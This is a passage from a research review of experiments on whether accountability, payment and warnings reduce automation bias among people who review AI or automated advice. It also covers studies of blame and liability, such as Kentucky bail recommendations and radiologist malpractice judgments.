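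The experiment also shows that commission errors can fall by a third even when people do not have to justify their decisions. An organisation considering accountability for its reviewers could try the cheaper measure first, or combine the two. Neither instructions nor explanations reduced omission errors, which are the harder problem.

### Airline pilots

Mosier and colleagues tested professional pilots, who were used to cockpits with computer displays and, unlike the students and other volunteers, had a professional reputation at stake. Assigned accountability had no significant effect on the pilots' performance in simulated flights, but those who felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors.

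This does not show that feeling accountable reduces automation bias. No one assigned pilots at random to feel accountable, so conscientiousness could explain both the feeling and the checking. If pilots describe their feelings after a flight, having checked carefully could also lead them to see themselves as people who take accountability seriously.

Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who described how they had reached their decisions were likely to "remember" cues they expected to see but that had not been present. If pilots misremember what was on their instruments, their reports of their own state of mind may also be unreliable.

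The finding also came from a post hoc analysis, run after the planned comparison had shown no difference. When researchers compare people on many attitudes, one will sometimes correlate with better performance by chance. A second experiment that predicted the pattern in advance would be more convincing.

Accountability may still help pilots, even though the assigned groups did not differ significantly. Airlines and regulators can already question pilots about their decisions, so an experimenter's announcement may add little. As an invented example, suppose that 35 of the 50 pilots in each group already feel accountable because of their profession, and that these pilots check eight of ten automated actions while the others check five. Both groups would then check 7.1 on average, and the experiment would find no difference even though feeling accountable made pilots check more.

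The same figures would appear if feeling accountable had no effect and the 35 pilots were just more careful people. To distinguish these explanations, experimenters would need a form of accountability that makes pilots feel more accountable. They would have to measure that feeling before the flight, confirm that it was stronger in the group held accountable, and then see whether that group checked more.

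Two conference papers from 1996 also report correlations with perceived accountability. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, described one experiment with students and one with commercial pilots. In both, participants who saw themselves as accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to verify that it was working correctly and made fewer errors. The title of Burdick and colleagues' paper, *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, implies a causal effect, but the reported result also concerns participants who perceived themselves as accountable. These papers should not count as independent confirmation, because they come from the same research group at about the same time and probably draw on some of the same participants.

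### An aid that is often wrong

Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, used much less reliable aids than the one in Skitka's 1999 experiment, which was right in the great majority of cases. In a simulated combat task, 52 undergraduates searched a scene and identified targets with the help of an automated aid. The aid was 80% reliable for some students and 60% reliable for others, and some of the students were held accountable.

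Students with the 60% aid made more identification errors than those with the 80% aid, but this difference disappeared among accountable students. This suggests that unaccountable students followed the aid too readily and repeated its mistakes, while accountable students relied more on their own search. If so, the result of the 2000 experiment extends to a task in which people judge an image for themselves, which is closer to reading a medical scan than comparing a message with a gauge is.

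However, the gap between the two groups could have narrowed because accountable students made fewer errors with the poor aid, which would be a clear benefit, or because they made more errors with the better aid, perhaps by rejecting good advice. The sample was also small. If the students were evenly divided, there were only 13 for each combination of reliability and accountability, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

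Errors alone also cannot be used to tell whether the students avoided them by inspecting the scene more closely or merely by becoming suspicious of the aid. Both may work equally well when the aid is wrong 40% of the time. With an aid that is right 95% of the time, suspicious students would do worse, because general suspicion would mostly lead them to reject correct advice.

### Accountability without an authority figure

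According to Wilkins, the researcher in the earlier experiments was present and acted as an authority figure. This makes it hard to tell whether participants were preparing to explain themselves or responding to the presence of someone in charge. The difference matters outside the laboratory because reviewers often work without a supervisor nearby.

Wilkins removed the authority figure as far as possible. The researcher posed as an assistant who knew little about the study, and participants trained themselves from a slide presentation. Half of them read on one slide that an expert would interview them afterwards and ask them to justify their strategies. The other half heard that a hard drive had broken and the computer was not collecting data, and an unplugged drive lay beside it to make the story believable.

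Participants then spent 16 minutes running a simulated hospital next to one run by a computer agent. They earned a point for each patient they treated, which required assigning a room and the right staff. For example, one type of patient needed a doctor and a nurse for 45 seconds, and another needed a surgeon and a nurse for 60 seconds. Participants could also lend staff to the agent, which shared its staff about as generously as they did. When one hospital was busy, the other was quiet, so lending could help both.

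The analysis covered 40 people, 20 in each group.

| Average per participant | Accountable | Not accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Staff lent to the agent | 13.9 | 9.25 |
| Patients treated by the participant | 79.6 | 82.6 |
| Patients treated by the agent | 57.95 | 53.2 |
| Patients treated in total | 137.55 | 135.8 |

Accountable participants lent 50% more staff than the others. Their own hospital treated three fewer patients, and the agent's treated almost five more. These differences were statistically significant, so a single slide was enough to change how people behaved. The difference in the total number of patients treated across both hospitals was not significant.

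Wilkins takes the extra lending as a sign that accountable participants were more engaged with the system as a whole. They may also have been preparing for the interview, since helping a struggling partner is easier to explain to an expert than keeping your staff to yourself, whether or not helping led to more treated patients.

Accountable participants did not report working harder. They rated their effort at 3.10 on a scale from 0 to 7, compared with 3.40 in the other group, and the two groups found the task about equally demanding mentally. However, León, Chiou and Wilkins (2021) reported in *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, a journal article on the experiment, that accountable participants took longer to make decisions. They may have been thinking more carefully, but they could equally have been hesitating.

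Wilkins also tried to measure accountability by asking participants how prepared they were to justify their decisions to an interviewer. The accountable group gave slightly lower ratings (5.55 out of 7, compared with 5.95), but the difference was not significant. The question may have measured confidence instead. People who believe that no record exists can feel well prepared because nobody could contradict them, while people who expect to be interviewed by an expert may start to doubt their reasons. The result therefore doesn't show whether the slide made participants feel more accountable.

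The experiment's main limitation as evidence on automation bias is that the agent gave no advice, so participants had no recommendation to verify and no wrong directive to follow. It shows only that accountability can change how people work with a machine when no one in authority is present. It also shares a weakness with the 2000 experiment, in that the unaccountable participants believed the computer was saving nothing.

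Of these studies, only the 2000 experiment showed that assigning accountability increased checking, and the effect depended on what people were accountable for. All of the studies made people expect to account for their performance, whereas *Check the box!* (Kupfer and colleagues, 2023) framed its experiment on hiring with AI in terms of responsibility.

| Study | Sample | Manipulation | Checking | Errors |
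|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) | 181 non-pilots in five groups | Justify overall performance or accuracy, compared with no recording | More | Fewer |
| Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) | Same experiment | Justify speed or tracking, compared with no recording | Less | No reduction |
| Mosier and colleagues | Airline pilots | Assigned accountability | No significant effect on performance | No significant effect on performance |
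| Mosier and colleagues | Same pilots | None (pilots who felt accountable compared with the rest) | More | Fewer |
| Shah and Bliss | 52 students | Accountable or not, with an aid 60% or 80% reliable | Not separated from errors | Extra errors with the 60% aid disappeared |
| Wilkins | 40 participants | Expected interview, with no authority figure present | No advice to check | No wrong advice to follow |

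## Experiments on accountability for AI-assisted decisions

Very few experiments have tested accountability with people who review AI output. The main ones cover hiring, medical diagnosis and, in a series of role-plays, service work. Their results conflict, and they differ in whether participants expected to be asked for an explanation. Several larger studies have instead tried to make reviewers more careful by paying them for accuracy or warning them that the AI makes mistakes.

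### Choosing job applicants with a dashboard

In *Check the box!*, Kupfer and colleagues asked 93 people, nine in ten of them full-time students, to imagine that they worked in human resources. For each of two posts, head of a marketing department and branch manager of a psychosocial facility, participants chose and ranked five of ten applicants. They had a printed job description and up to ten minutes per post.

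A dashboard rated each applicant's suitability on its opening page. Participants could click on an applicant to see an overview of their background, detailed pages on their education, abilities and personality, and a transcript of their conversation with a chatbot. The experimenters planted three errors in each task. The dashboard overrated two applicants who did not meet an essential requirement, and underrated one because it had not recognised the academic title "Magister". Participants could find these errors only by looking at an applicant's background.

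Everyone read a short description of the dashboard, and the control group read nothing else. One group also read that similar systems had made errors and that it was essential to check all the relevant information. Another group read that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives applicants the right not to be subject to purely automated decisions. This group also read that they were obliged to verify the dashboard's assessment, were responsible for the selection, and would later "answer questions about the reasoning behind your selection decision".

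| Average per participant | Control (28 people) | Responsibility text (32) | Error warning (33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt responsible under the GDPR (1 to 5) | 2.64 | 3.50 | 2.70 |
| Detailed pages opened, first post | 8.32 | 10.47 | 15.18 |
| Detailed pages opened, second post | 8.43 | 9.91 | 14.76 |
| Seconds spent on chatbot transcripts, second post | 15.2 | 17.8 | 32.2 |
| Suitable applicants chosen (of 5), first post | 4.10 | 4.16 | 4.39 |
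| Suitable applicants chosen (of 5), second post | 4.46 | 4.19 | 4.39 |

The responsibility text had no significant effect on checking or on the choices. The warned group opened significantly more of the detailed pages for the first post and used the chatbot transcripts significantly more for the second. Most other measures of checking did not differ significantly, and the warned group did not choose significantly better applicants.

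The responsibility group reported feeling more responsible, but the question was poor. It asked participants whether they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible "due to the GDPR", and only this group had read about the GDPR. Some may have agreed simply because they recognised the reason. Agreeing also meant saying that they had checked, which their recorded behaviour hardly supports.

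With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. By the usual formula, a simple comparison between two groups needs almost 100 people per group to detect an effect of 0.4 standard deviations, whereas Kupfer and colleagues calculated that 90 participants would be enough. For the first post, the confidence interval for the responsibility text runs from about four fewer detailed pages than the control group to about eight more, so it includes a benefit as large as the one from the warning.

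The task was also easy. Someone choosing at random would pick 2.5 suitable applicants on average, and every group picked more than four out of five, so better checking could not have improved the result by much. Participants who opened more of the detailed pages chose better, with a correlation of 0.49 for the first post and 0.34 for the second. If opening more pages caused the better choices for the first post, the warned group's extra pages should have led it to choose about a quarter of an applicant more. It chose 0.29 more suitable applicants than the control group for that post, a difference too small for this experiment to confirm. For the second post it did no better than the control group, but its clearest increase in checking was in the chatbot transcripts, where the planted errors did not appear.

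Only ten of the 93 participants in the hiring experiment had any experience of human resources, and professionals might have responded differently. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) reviewed research on AI assistance and found conflicting results on automation bias, even among domain experts. They count insufficient testing with the intended users among the field's main problems.

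### Why the responsibility text may have failed

Kupfer and colleagues suggest that the text failed because performance improves when people are responsible for the decision process, but not when they are responsible for the outcome. This explanation does not fit their instructions well, because participants read not only that they were responsible for the decision but also that they would be asked about their reasoning, which is the usual way to create process accountability.

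Their other, more convincing explanation is that the control group may have felt answerable too, because people in experiments generally expect the researchers to evaluate them. The participants sat in a university computer room, and nobody told the control group that its performance did not matter. The 2000 flight-simulator experiment, by contrast, compared its accountable participants with people who thought nobody was recording them.

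Accountable participants also had to justify different things in the two experiments. In the simulator, each accountable group had to justify either its overall performance or one named aspect of it, such as accuracy. In the hiring experiment, participants had to justify their reasoning about a choice. They could have prepared by thinking of reasons to prefer each applicant, and the dashboard's ratings and keywords already supplied some.

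It was also unclear whom the hiring participants would answer to. The responsibility text did not name anyone who would ask the questions or mention any consequence of a poor answer, so participants had little reason to imagine a questioner whose approval mattered. Some may have expected only the questionnaire that usually comes at the end of a psychology experiment. In the simulator experiments, by contrast, the researcher was present as an authority figure, according to Wilkins.

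The legal duty was not very believable either. The GDPR protects real applicants, so students pretending to recruit could not have broken it. The flight-simulator participants had to answer for something they were really doing, even though the aircraft was imaginary. The experimenters in the hiring study also never asked for the promised justification, but participants learned this only at the end.

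The result also resembles one from Skitka's training experiment, in which telling participants to verify the aid did not significantly reduce commission errors but explaining those errors did. The responsibility text similarly relied on an obligation to verify. The error warning also included an instruction to check, but it gave people a reason to expect that they would find errors.

### Making doctors responsible for a diagnosis

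A larger effect appeared in an experiment where the reminder of responsibility came at a particular moment. Liu and Wu's *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (July 2026) reported the experiment, which involved 96 licensed physicians in China. It used advice from a current AI model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, whereas the hiring experiment used a dashboard its researchers had built.

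The physicians diagnosed ten written cases adapted from China's medical licensing examination, half of them easy and half difficult. For each case, they gave a diagnosis and rated their confidence before seeing the AI's diagnosis and rationale. They could revise their diagnosis if the AI's was different; otherwise, they went on to the next case.

Liu and Wu randomly assigned 24 physicians to each of four groups. One group read that physicians bore full responsibility, and another read that physicians and the AI's developers shared it equally. A "dynamic" group saw a reminder of responsibility when the physician and the AI disagreed. The control group received no statement about responsibility.

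| Group | Correct final diagnoses | Gap between confidence and accuracy (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Reminder at disagreement | 71.7% | 0.040 |

Full responsibility made almost no difference to accuracy, although the confidence interval includes changes of up to about nine percentage points either way. The reminder at disagreement raised accuracy by 12.5 points. Equal responsibility may have lowered accuracy, but the difference was not statistically significant.

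The full responsibility condition is a good test of the common practice of declaring that the user remains responsible. It is a weaker test of accountability, because nobody was going to question the physicians about their decisions. Physicians are also used to being responsible for their diagnoses, so they probably learned little from the statement.

Liu and Wu suggest that reminders at moments of disagreement could reduce automation bias, but their results also support a different interpretation. All four groups were about equally accurate before they saw the AI's advice, and the physicians who received reminders changed their diagnoses more often than the control group, so their advantage came from their revisions. The reminders may have helped mainly by persuading physicians to take good advice they would otherwise have ignored. That would improve care by correcting too little reliance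 on the AI rather than by reducing automation bias.

The experiment also lacked a group that saw a neutral prompt, such as "please look at this case again", whenever the diagnoses differed, so we cannot tell whether the mention of responsibility mattered or only the interruption did. A reminder triggered by disagreement also cannot appear when a physician and the AI make the same mistake, or when a reviewer sees the recommendation before forming a view.

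The confidence results also warrant caution. Liu and Wu measure the gap between a physician's confidence, from 0 to 1, and the accuracy of the diagnosis, scored 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. If they calculated this for each diagnosis, an average gap of 0.040 would mean that physicians who were wrong in 28% of cases had almost no confidence in their wrong answers and almost complete confidence in their right ones. That is unlikely, so the figure may come from averages across cases. A larger replication would be useful before hospitals adopt the idea.

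### Answering to a manager in service work

The strongest support for accountability comes from six scenario experiments with 1,370 participants in *When humans stop thinking* (Le and Kunz, 2026). The paper studies "AI complacency", in which employees neglect to check AI output even when it contains factual errors.

In the first experiment, participants imagined working at a marketing agency with a clothing shop as a client. The shop wanted four social media posts that mentioned its opening hours, click-and-collect service and free shipping on orders over $50, so participants knew the correct details before they reviewed the AI-written posts. In the high-accountability condition, they read that they had to verify everything thoroughly, submit the posts to their manager for review and justify themselves. Later experiments used other tasks, such as a customer's refund request and a warranty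 claim. One of the six experiments studied 160 service employees.

Le and Kunz found that people with low accountability for checking were more complacent and more likely to approve output that contained errors. They also report that complacency led to more commission errors when people were accountable for the process of their work than when they were accountable for the outcome. They reason that people judged on their process can mistake following the procedure for checking properly.

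Unlike the hiring experiment, these scenarios gave participants a specific audience with an obvious reason to ask questions, which might explain why accountability worked here. But the high-accountability instructions also told people to check thoroughly and, as with the goals in the 2000 experiment, that instruction alone might have had much the same effect. Participants also only imagined the manager, and some of the outcomes were their willingness to check and their inclination to trust wrong output. Employees with a queue of real customers may check less than people say they would in a scenario.

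### Payment compared with accountability

Researchers have more often used money to raise the stakes. In *Raising the Stakes*, Haduong and Smith (2024) found that performance pressure improved the decisions of crowdworkers who used AI to help them look for fake reviews. A larger project examined whether payment makes people more willing to admit they do not know an answer.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. All participants got the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that online texts rarely mention, so that the AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always be wrong.

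In the first experiment, people without access to the AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for those who could consult it. Three later experiments added paid conditions, in which participants earned $0.10 for each correct answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost anything by saying they did not know. These rules were explained once at the start of Study 2 and repeated at every question in Study 3 (843 participants) and Study 4. In Study 4, participants also saw the AI's advice automatically instead of having to ask for it.

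| Unpaid, then paid | Declined to answer, no AI | Declined to answer, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 | 17%, 21% | 1%, 2% | 28%, 33% | 10%, 17% |
| Study 3 | 32%, 41% | 2%, 8% | 28%, 27% | 11%, 16% |
| Study 4 | 35%, 39% | 1%, 7% | 27%, 27% | 7%, 14% |

Payment made people somewhat more careful with the AI. In Study 3, paid participants asked for its advice on 4.53 of the six questions, compared with 5.27 for unpaid participants. They also answered correctly more often and admitted ignorance more often. But the effect of payment was small compared with that of the AI itself. Paid participants with the AI still answered about three quarters of the questions wrongly, which on average would have cost them more than 35 cents over the six questions. They could have avoided any loss by declining to answer.

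The stakes were low, and Marcoccia and colleagues leave open whether larger or reputational stakes would have a stronger effect. They describe their payments as a natural parallel to the accountability in the 2000 flight-simulator experiment because both reduced reliance on wrong advice. They acknowledge that they did not record whether participants verified the advice elsewhere, so the parallel applies only to the answers people gave, not to how they reached them.

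Paying participants for correct answers resembles outcome accountability in that people benefit from better results. Participants earn ten cents for a correct answer and lose ten cents for a wrong one, whether they guessed or reasoned carefully. But they don't have to explain their decisions to anyone, so they don't have to think about what a critic might ask.

The payment rule also made the cost of each option clear, including the option of saying "I don't know". Reviewers who expect questions from a manager must guess how the manager will react. Some may worry that admitting ignorance looks incompetent, and others may think that "the AI recommended it" is an acceptable answer. Under the payment rule, a wrong answer costs ten cents regardless of the reason for it. Accountability could therefore work better or worse than payment, depending on the audience.

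The film experiments also cannot show whether payment makes people better at telling good advice from bad, because the AI was almost always wrong and anyone who ignored it for any reason would have done better. *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives*, a trial scheduled for autumn 2026, uses recommendations that are right two thirds of the time. This is closer to ordinary work, where people who reject advice indiscriminately also miss good advice.

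### Warnings as an alternative

Warnings take fewer resources than payment or accountability and, unlike accountability, give people information about how far to trust the system. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments that tested them. Participants classified pictures of fictitious tissue samples as positive or negative for an invented disease, depending on whether most of the cells were dark or light. A simulated AI labelled 60 samples and was consistently wrong about the ten that had one mixture of colours. The picture and the label appeared together, so participants could check the advice by looking at the picture.

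Experiment 1 had 175 students in three groups. The first read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, the second read that 80% were correct, and a control group read neither. On the samples the AI got wrong, the first group made errors 13% of the time, the second 20%, and the control group 29%. The first group made significantly fewer errors than the control group only in the second half of the AI-assisted task. In Experiment 2, with 198 participants, a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes reduced the error rate from about 30% to 17%.

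The same general warning had little effect in Experiment 3. While the AI was on, warned participants made errors on 32% of the samples it got wrong, and unwarned participants on 35%. A group that worked without the AI made errors on only 4% of those samples. Warnings therefore don't reliably prevent these errors, even in a task that most people can do well on their own.

Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning in Experiment 3 still protected people after the AI was turned off, but the evidence for this is weak. At that stage, the error rates on the same kind of sample were 15% for warned participants, 24% for unwarned participants and 6% for those who had never had the AI's help. Only the unwarned group differed significantly from the group without AI, and the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other.

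Warnings did not seem to make people reject good advice. In Experiment 1, the groups performed about equally well on samples that the AI labelled correctly.

It is unclear why warnings sometimes help. In Experiment 1, the control group estimated that 22% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, and the true figure was about 17%. These participants knew by the end that the AI made mistakes, but they had still followed many of its wrong recommendations. An early warning may work partly by directing attention to the samples, which is also what accountability is meant to do. If so, using both might add little. If accountability instead motivates people to check and a warning tells them what to look for, the combination could work better than either alone. The hiring experiment gave the two messages to separate groups, so it did not test them together.

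### Trials without results so far

Busuioc and Alon-Barkat's *Can accountability moderate decision-makers' biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?* describes a planned experiment on people's tendency to follow an algorithm selectively, when its advice matches their stereotypes. Randomly chosen participants would be made accountable before they decide, which is when earlier research suggests accountability works best. The experiment would test whether accountability reduces discrimination as well as inattention.

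Dharanikota and Ilango (2026), in *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, registered a trial in which about 400 people forecast demand for products, most of them with the help of an AI tool. Some participants learn that they are responsible for the AI's errors, and others that an external analytics team is. The trial measures how accurate the final forecasts are and how far people move towards the AI's forecast. For example, someone who first predicts sales of 100, sees an AI forecast of 140 and settles on 120 has moved halfway, which gives a score of 0.5.

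This design varies whether the participant or the analytics team answers for the AI's errors, but the team also monitors and corrects the AI. Participants who hear about the team may rely on the AI more because they will not be blamed for its errors, or because they reasonably expect a supervised system to make fewer mistakes. A third version, in which the team monitors the AI but the participant remains responsible for its errors, would separate these explanations.

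A second experiment, also with about 400 people, will examine three parts of accountability separately: who bears the blame, whether anyone monitors performance, and whether users can challenge the AI's output. The trial is due to run until December 2027.

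## When agreeing with the AI protects the reviewer from blame

Accountability gives reviewers a reason to avoid blame. They can do that by checking the AI's output, but also by making a defensive decision, the one that is easiest to justify. If they know what their manager thinks of the system, the safe choice is to agree with the manager. But agreeing with the AI can be safe even when they know nothing about the person they answer to, because they can point to the recommendation if it turns out to be bad. If they reject a recommendation that turns out to be good, they have to explain why they thought they knew better.

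### How unequal blame changes the decision

If a reviewer has only two options, such as approving or refusing an application, rejecting a wrong recommendation always leads to the right decision. This leaves four possible results.

| | Reviewer turns out right | Reviewer turns out wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the AI | The AI was right: no blame | The AI was wrong: blame *A* |
| Overrides the AI | The AI was wrong: no blame | The AI was right: blame *O* |

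Suppose that, after looking at the case, the reviewer thinks there is a probability *p* that the AI is wrong. If *A* is the blame for agreeing with the AI when it is wrong and *O* is the blame for overriding it when it is right, the expected blame is *p* × *A* for agreeing and (1 − *p*) × *O* for overriding. A reviewer who only wants to avoid blame will override when agreeing has the higher expected blame, which happens when *p* is greater than *O* / (*A* + *O*).

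| Blame for a wrong agreement | Blame for a wrong override | Overriding is worthwhile if the chance of AI error is above |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 10 | 15 | 60% |
| 10 | 30 | 75% |
| 10 | 90 | 90% |

Suppose a reviewer wants to minimize blame. If wrongly agreeing with the AI and wrongly overriding it bring equal blame, the reviewer overrides whenever they think the AI is more likely to be wrong than right. Now suppose wrongly agreeing brings 10 units of blame, wrongly overriding brings 30, and the reviewer is 60% sure that the AI is wrong. The expected blame is 6 units for agreeing (60% of 10) and 12 for overriding (40% of 30), so the reviewer accepts a recommendation they think is probably wrong.

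Most reviewers also care about getting the decision right. If either mistake would cause them 20 units of regret, then without accountability they will override the AI when they think it is more than 50% likely to be wrong. Adding 10 units of blame for a wrong agreement and 30 for a wrong override raises that threshold to 50 / 80, or 62.5%. Doubling the blame raises it to about 67%. When wrong overrides bring more blame than wrong agreements, as they do here, stronger accountability makes reviewers more likely to agree with the AI.

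Unequal blame can also make checking pointless. In the flight simulator, one look at the gauges could justify an override at any of the thresholds in the table. A second look at a medical image might only raise the reviewer's estimate of the chance of an AI error from 5% to 60%. A reviewer with a threshold of 50% would then override the AI, but one with a threshold of 75% would agree with it with or without the second look.

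Whether a reviewer should accept an AI's judgment depends on how likely it is to be right and how much harm each possible mistake would do to the people affected. Missing a brain bleed is much worse than ordering an unnecessary scan, so a radiologist should often accept an AI's warning of a bleed even if it is probably false. Blame distorts these decisions when it does not match the harm each mistake causes.

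### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

The best-known evidence that recommendations protect decision makers from blame comes from a study of judges. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) used a change in Kentucky law to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the prediction behind it.

When the police arrest someone in Kentucky, a judge decides over the phone, usually within minutes, whether the person must post money to leave jail before trial. From March 2011, court staff used a 12-question checklist to score the risk, from 0 to 24, that a defendant would miss court or be rearrested. Judges could hear whether the risk was low (0–5), moderate (6–13) or high (14 or more), but not the score.

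In June 2011 a new law recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail (Albright calls such release "lenient bail"). The law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change the risk scoring. Judges could override the recommendation by giving the court officer a reason, and a few words such as "flight risk" were enough.

Albright analysed about 131,000 cases. Before the law, judges granted lenient bail to 31% of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. Afterwards this share rose by about 15 percentage points relative to the share for high-risk defendants, an increase of roughly half.

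To estimate the effect on borderline defendants, Albright compared those just below the cut-off of 14 with those just above it. Before the law, defendants just below were 6.5 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail, partly because judges heard "moderate" instead of "high". After the law, the gap grew to 12.7 points. That 6.2-point increase is about 40% of the 16% rate for defendants with a score of 14.

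This might still overstate the effect of the recommendation, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had previously ignored. Albright estimated from a different cut-off, between low and moderate risk, that judges had already used the levels in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the other 20% gives an effect of 4.6 to 6.2 points, so the recommendation raised lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30–40%.

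The recommendation also affected decisions when the prediction could have given judges almost no new information. Among people charged only with a misdemeanour who had no risk factors, the share of lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points from 66%.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation reduced the blame judges would face for a visible mistake. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the public can blame the judge, but if the judge keeps that person in jail, nobody can find out whether they would have committed one.

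Suppose, for simplicity, that money bail always leads to detention. Detaining someone draws 1 unit of criticism for the judge, and a release that ends in a crime draws 10. The judge will set money bail whenever the chance of a crime is above 10%. If the recommendation removes half of the blame for a release that ends in a crime, the threshold rises to 20%, and the judge now releases defendants whose risk is between 10% and 20%.

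In this account, judges were already making defensive decisions before they had the recommendation, and it allowed them to make fewer by protecting them from blame. Such protection makes people more likely to follow whatever the system recommends, which helps if the recommendation is better than the cautious choice they would otherwise have made.

### Liability or anchoring

Albright's evidence that recommendations reduce judges' liability is that judges changed their decisions although the predictions had not changed. This suggests that recommendations do more than pass on predictions, but they could affect decisions in ways other than reducing liability. Albright did not measure blame or ask the judges about it.

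Another possible explanation is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a suggested value or option. A judge who hears "the recommendation is release" may start from release and look for reasons to depart from it, even if nobody will criticise the decision. Judges may also have taken the law as a statement of what the legislature wanted and tried to comply with it. Like the liability explanation, both of these predict more lenient decisions below the cut-off and no change above it.

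Albright supports the liability explanation with anecdotes from outside Kentucky. Judges in New York said in court that they had released people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a district attorney faced calls for removal after a man who had been released on low bail, contrary to his risk assessment, committed a lethal crime. These cases show that recommendations can affect how people assign blame, but they don't show that concern about blame influenced Kentucky's judges.

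Albright also changed the wording of the explanation, from "reputational cover" in the earlier version (Albright, 2024) to reduced liability in the 2025 version. Albright's abstract on the Minneapolis Fed's website uses a broader phrase, "changing the cost of certain decisions", which could include the minor inconvenience of having to give a reason.

Elections help separate fear of blame from anchoring, because an approaching vote should not make a recommendation a stronger anchor. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before a competitive election. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed, so the added scrutiny increased agreement with the algorithm without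 making its use more effective.

The liability explanation fits this finding better than anchoring does. However, detention is probably the safer choice for a judge before an election even without an algorithm, because voters hear about released defendants who commit crimes but not about detained defendants who wouldn't have committed any. The judges may have become harsher for that reason, and agreed with the algorithm only because it also recommended detention.

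Two features of the Kentucky case limit what it shows about AI. First, the recommendation came from elected lawmakers, and Albright told McKay that "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature" (*Who decides?*, 2025). A reviewer who follows a commercial AI product can't shift blame to a legislature. Second, judges still rejected most recommendations in borderline cases. Among defendants with a score of 13, lenient decisions rose from 18% to about 28%, so judges still set money bail for roughly seven in ten.

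Other research suggests that Kentucky may be an unusually strong case. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviewed studies of risk assessment tools in criminal courts and concluded that the tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions, and that judges often override them.

### How jurors judge a radiologist who disagreed with AI

Whether agreeing with the AI protects reviewers depends on the people who judge them. In a study published in NEJM AI, radiology researcher Michael Bernstein and his colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors in imaginary malpractice cases. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the results.

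In one of the cases, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. Just over 56% of participants sided with the plaintiff when the description did not mention AI, compared with 50% when an AI had also missed the bleed and nearly 75% when the AI had found it and the radiologist had disagreed. Agreeing with the AI gave the radiologist little more protection than working alone, but disagreeing with it was much more damaging.

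The blame table shows how a radiologist might respond, depending on what the AI finds. If the AI reports a bleed, a radiologist who wrongly agrees orders an unnecessary follow-up, which is unlikely to lead to a lawsuit, while one who wrongly disagrees misses a bleed that the AI found. The defensive choice is therefore to agree, even when the AI is probably wrong.

If the AI instead reports a normal scan, a radiologist who wrongly agrees misses a bleed, while one who wrongly disagrees orders an unnecessary follow-up. The defensive choice may then be to override the AI at the slightest doubt. Fear of malpractice claims therefore encourages radiologists to accept an AI's warnings but not necessarily its normal results. In both cases, patients have more follow-up tests.

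Knowing how often the AI is wrong can lead people to blame the radiologist less. Some participants learned the AI's false omission rate, which is how often it is wrong when it reports a normal scan. When both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, this information reduced the share who sided with the plaintiff from a half to a third. Bernstein thinks people tend to assume that AI gets everything right, and judge radiologists more kindly once they know it doesn't.

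A careful process can also protect the reviewer from blame. In a later experiment by the same group, described in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026), 282 people judged a radiologist who had rejected an AI's correct warning of a brain bleed. The radiologist had read the scan either once, after the warning, or twice, before and after it. Nearly 75% of participants found that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care after one reading, compared with 53% after two.

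The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions, so the additional reading protected them without helping the patient. But if hospitals required both readings to make it safer for radiologists to disagree with the AI, radiologists would also form their own view before seeing the AI's. AJMC (2026), a medical news outlet, noted that nobody knows whether a second reading would reduce liability when the AI misses the abnormality. The participants also did not sit through a trial or discuss the case as a jury would.

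### Evidence against the cover theory

According to the theory that AI advice protects decision makers from blame, people who follow bad advice are blamed less than those who make the same mistake alone, and people who reject good advice are blamed more.

*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) reports an experiment with real money that supports both parts. Participants decided whether to punish people who had received advice from an AI, a person or no one, and had then behaved selfishly or generously. Participants had to spend their own money to punish someone, which gave them a reason not to do it casually.

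Participants punished selfish people less if those people had been advised to be selfish, and more if they had been advised to be generous, than if they had received no advice. The punishment did not depend on whether the advice came from an AI or a person, even though participants held people more responsible for following selfish advice from an AI than from a human. Selfish advice from an AI therefore protected people from some punishment, but no more than the same advice from a human did. The experiment concerned people who knew they were being selfish, whereas a reviewer who accepts a wrong recommendation has usually made an honest mistake.

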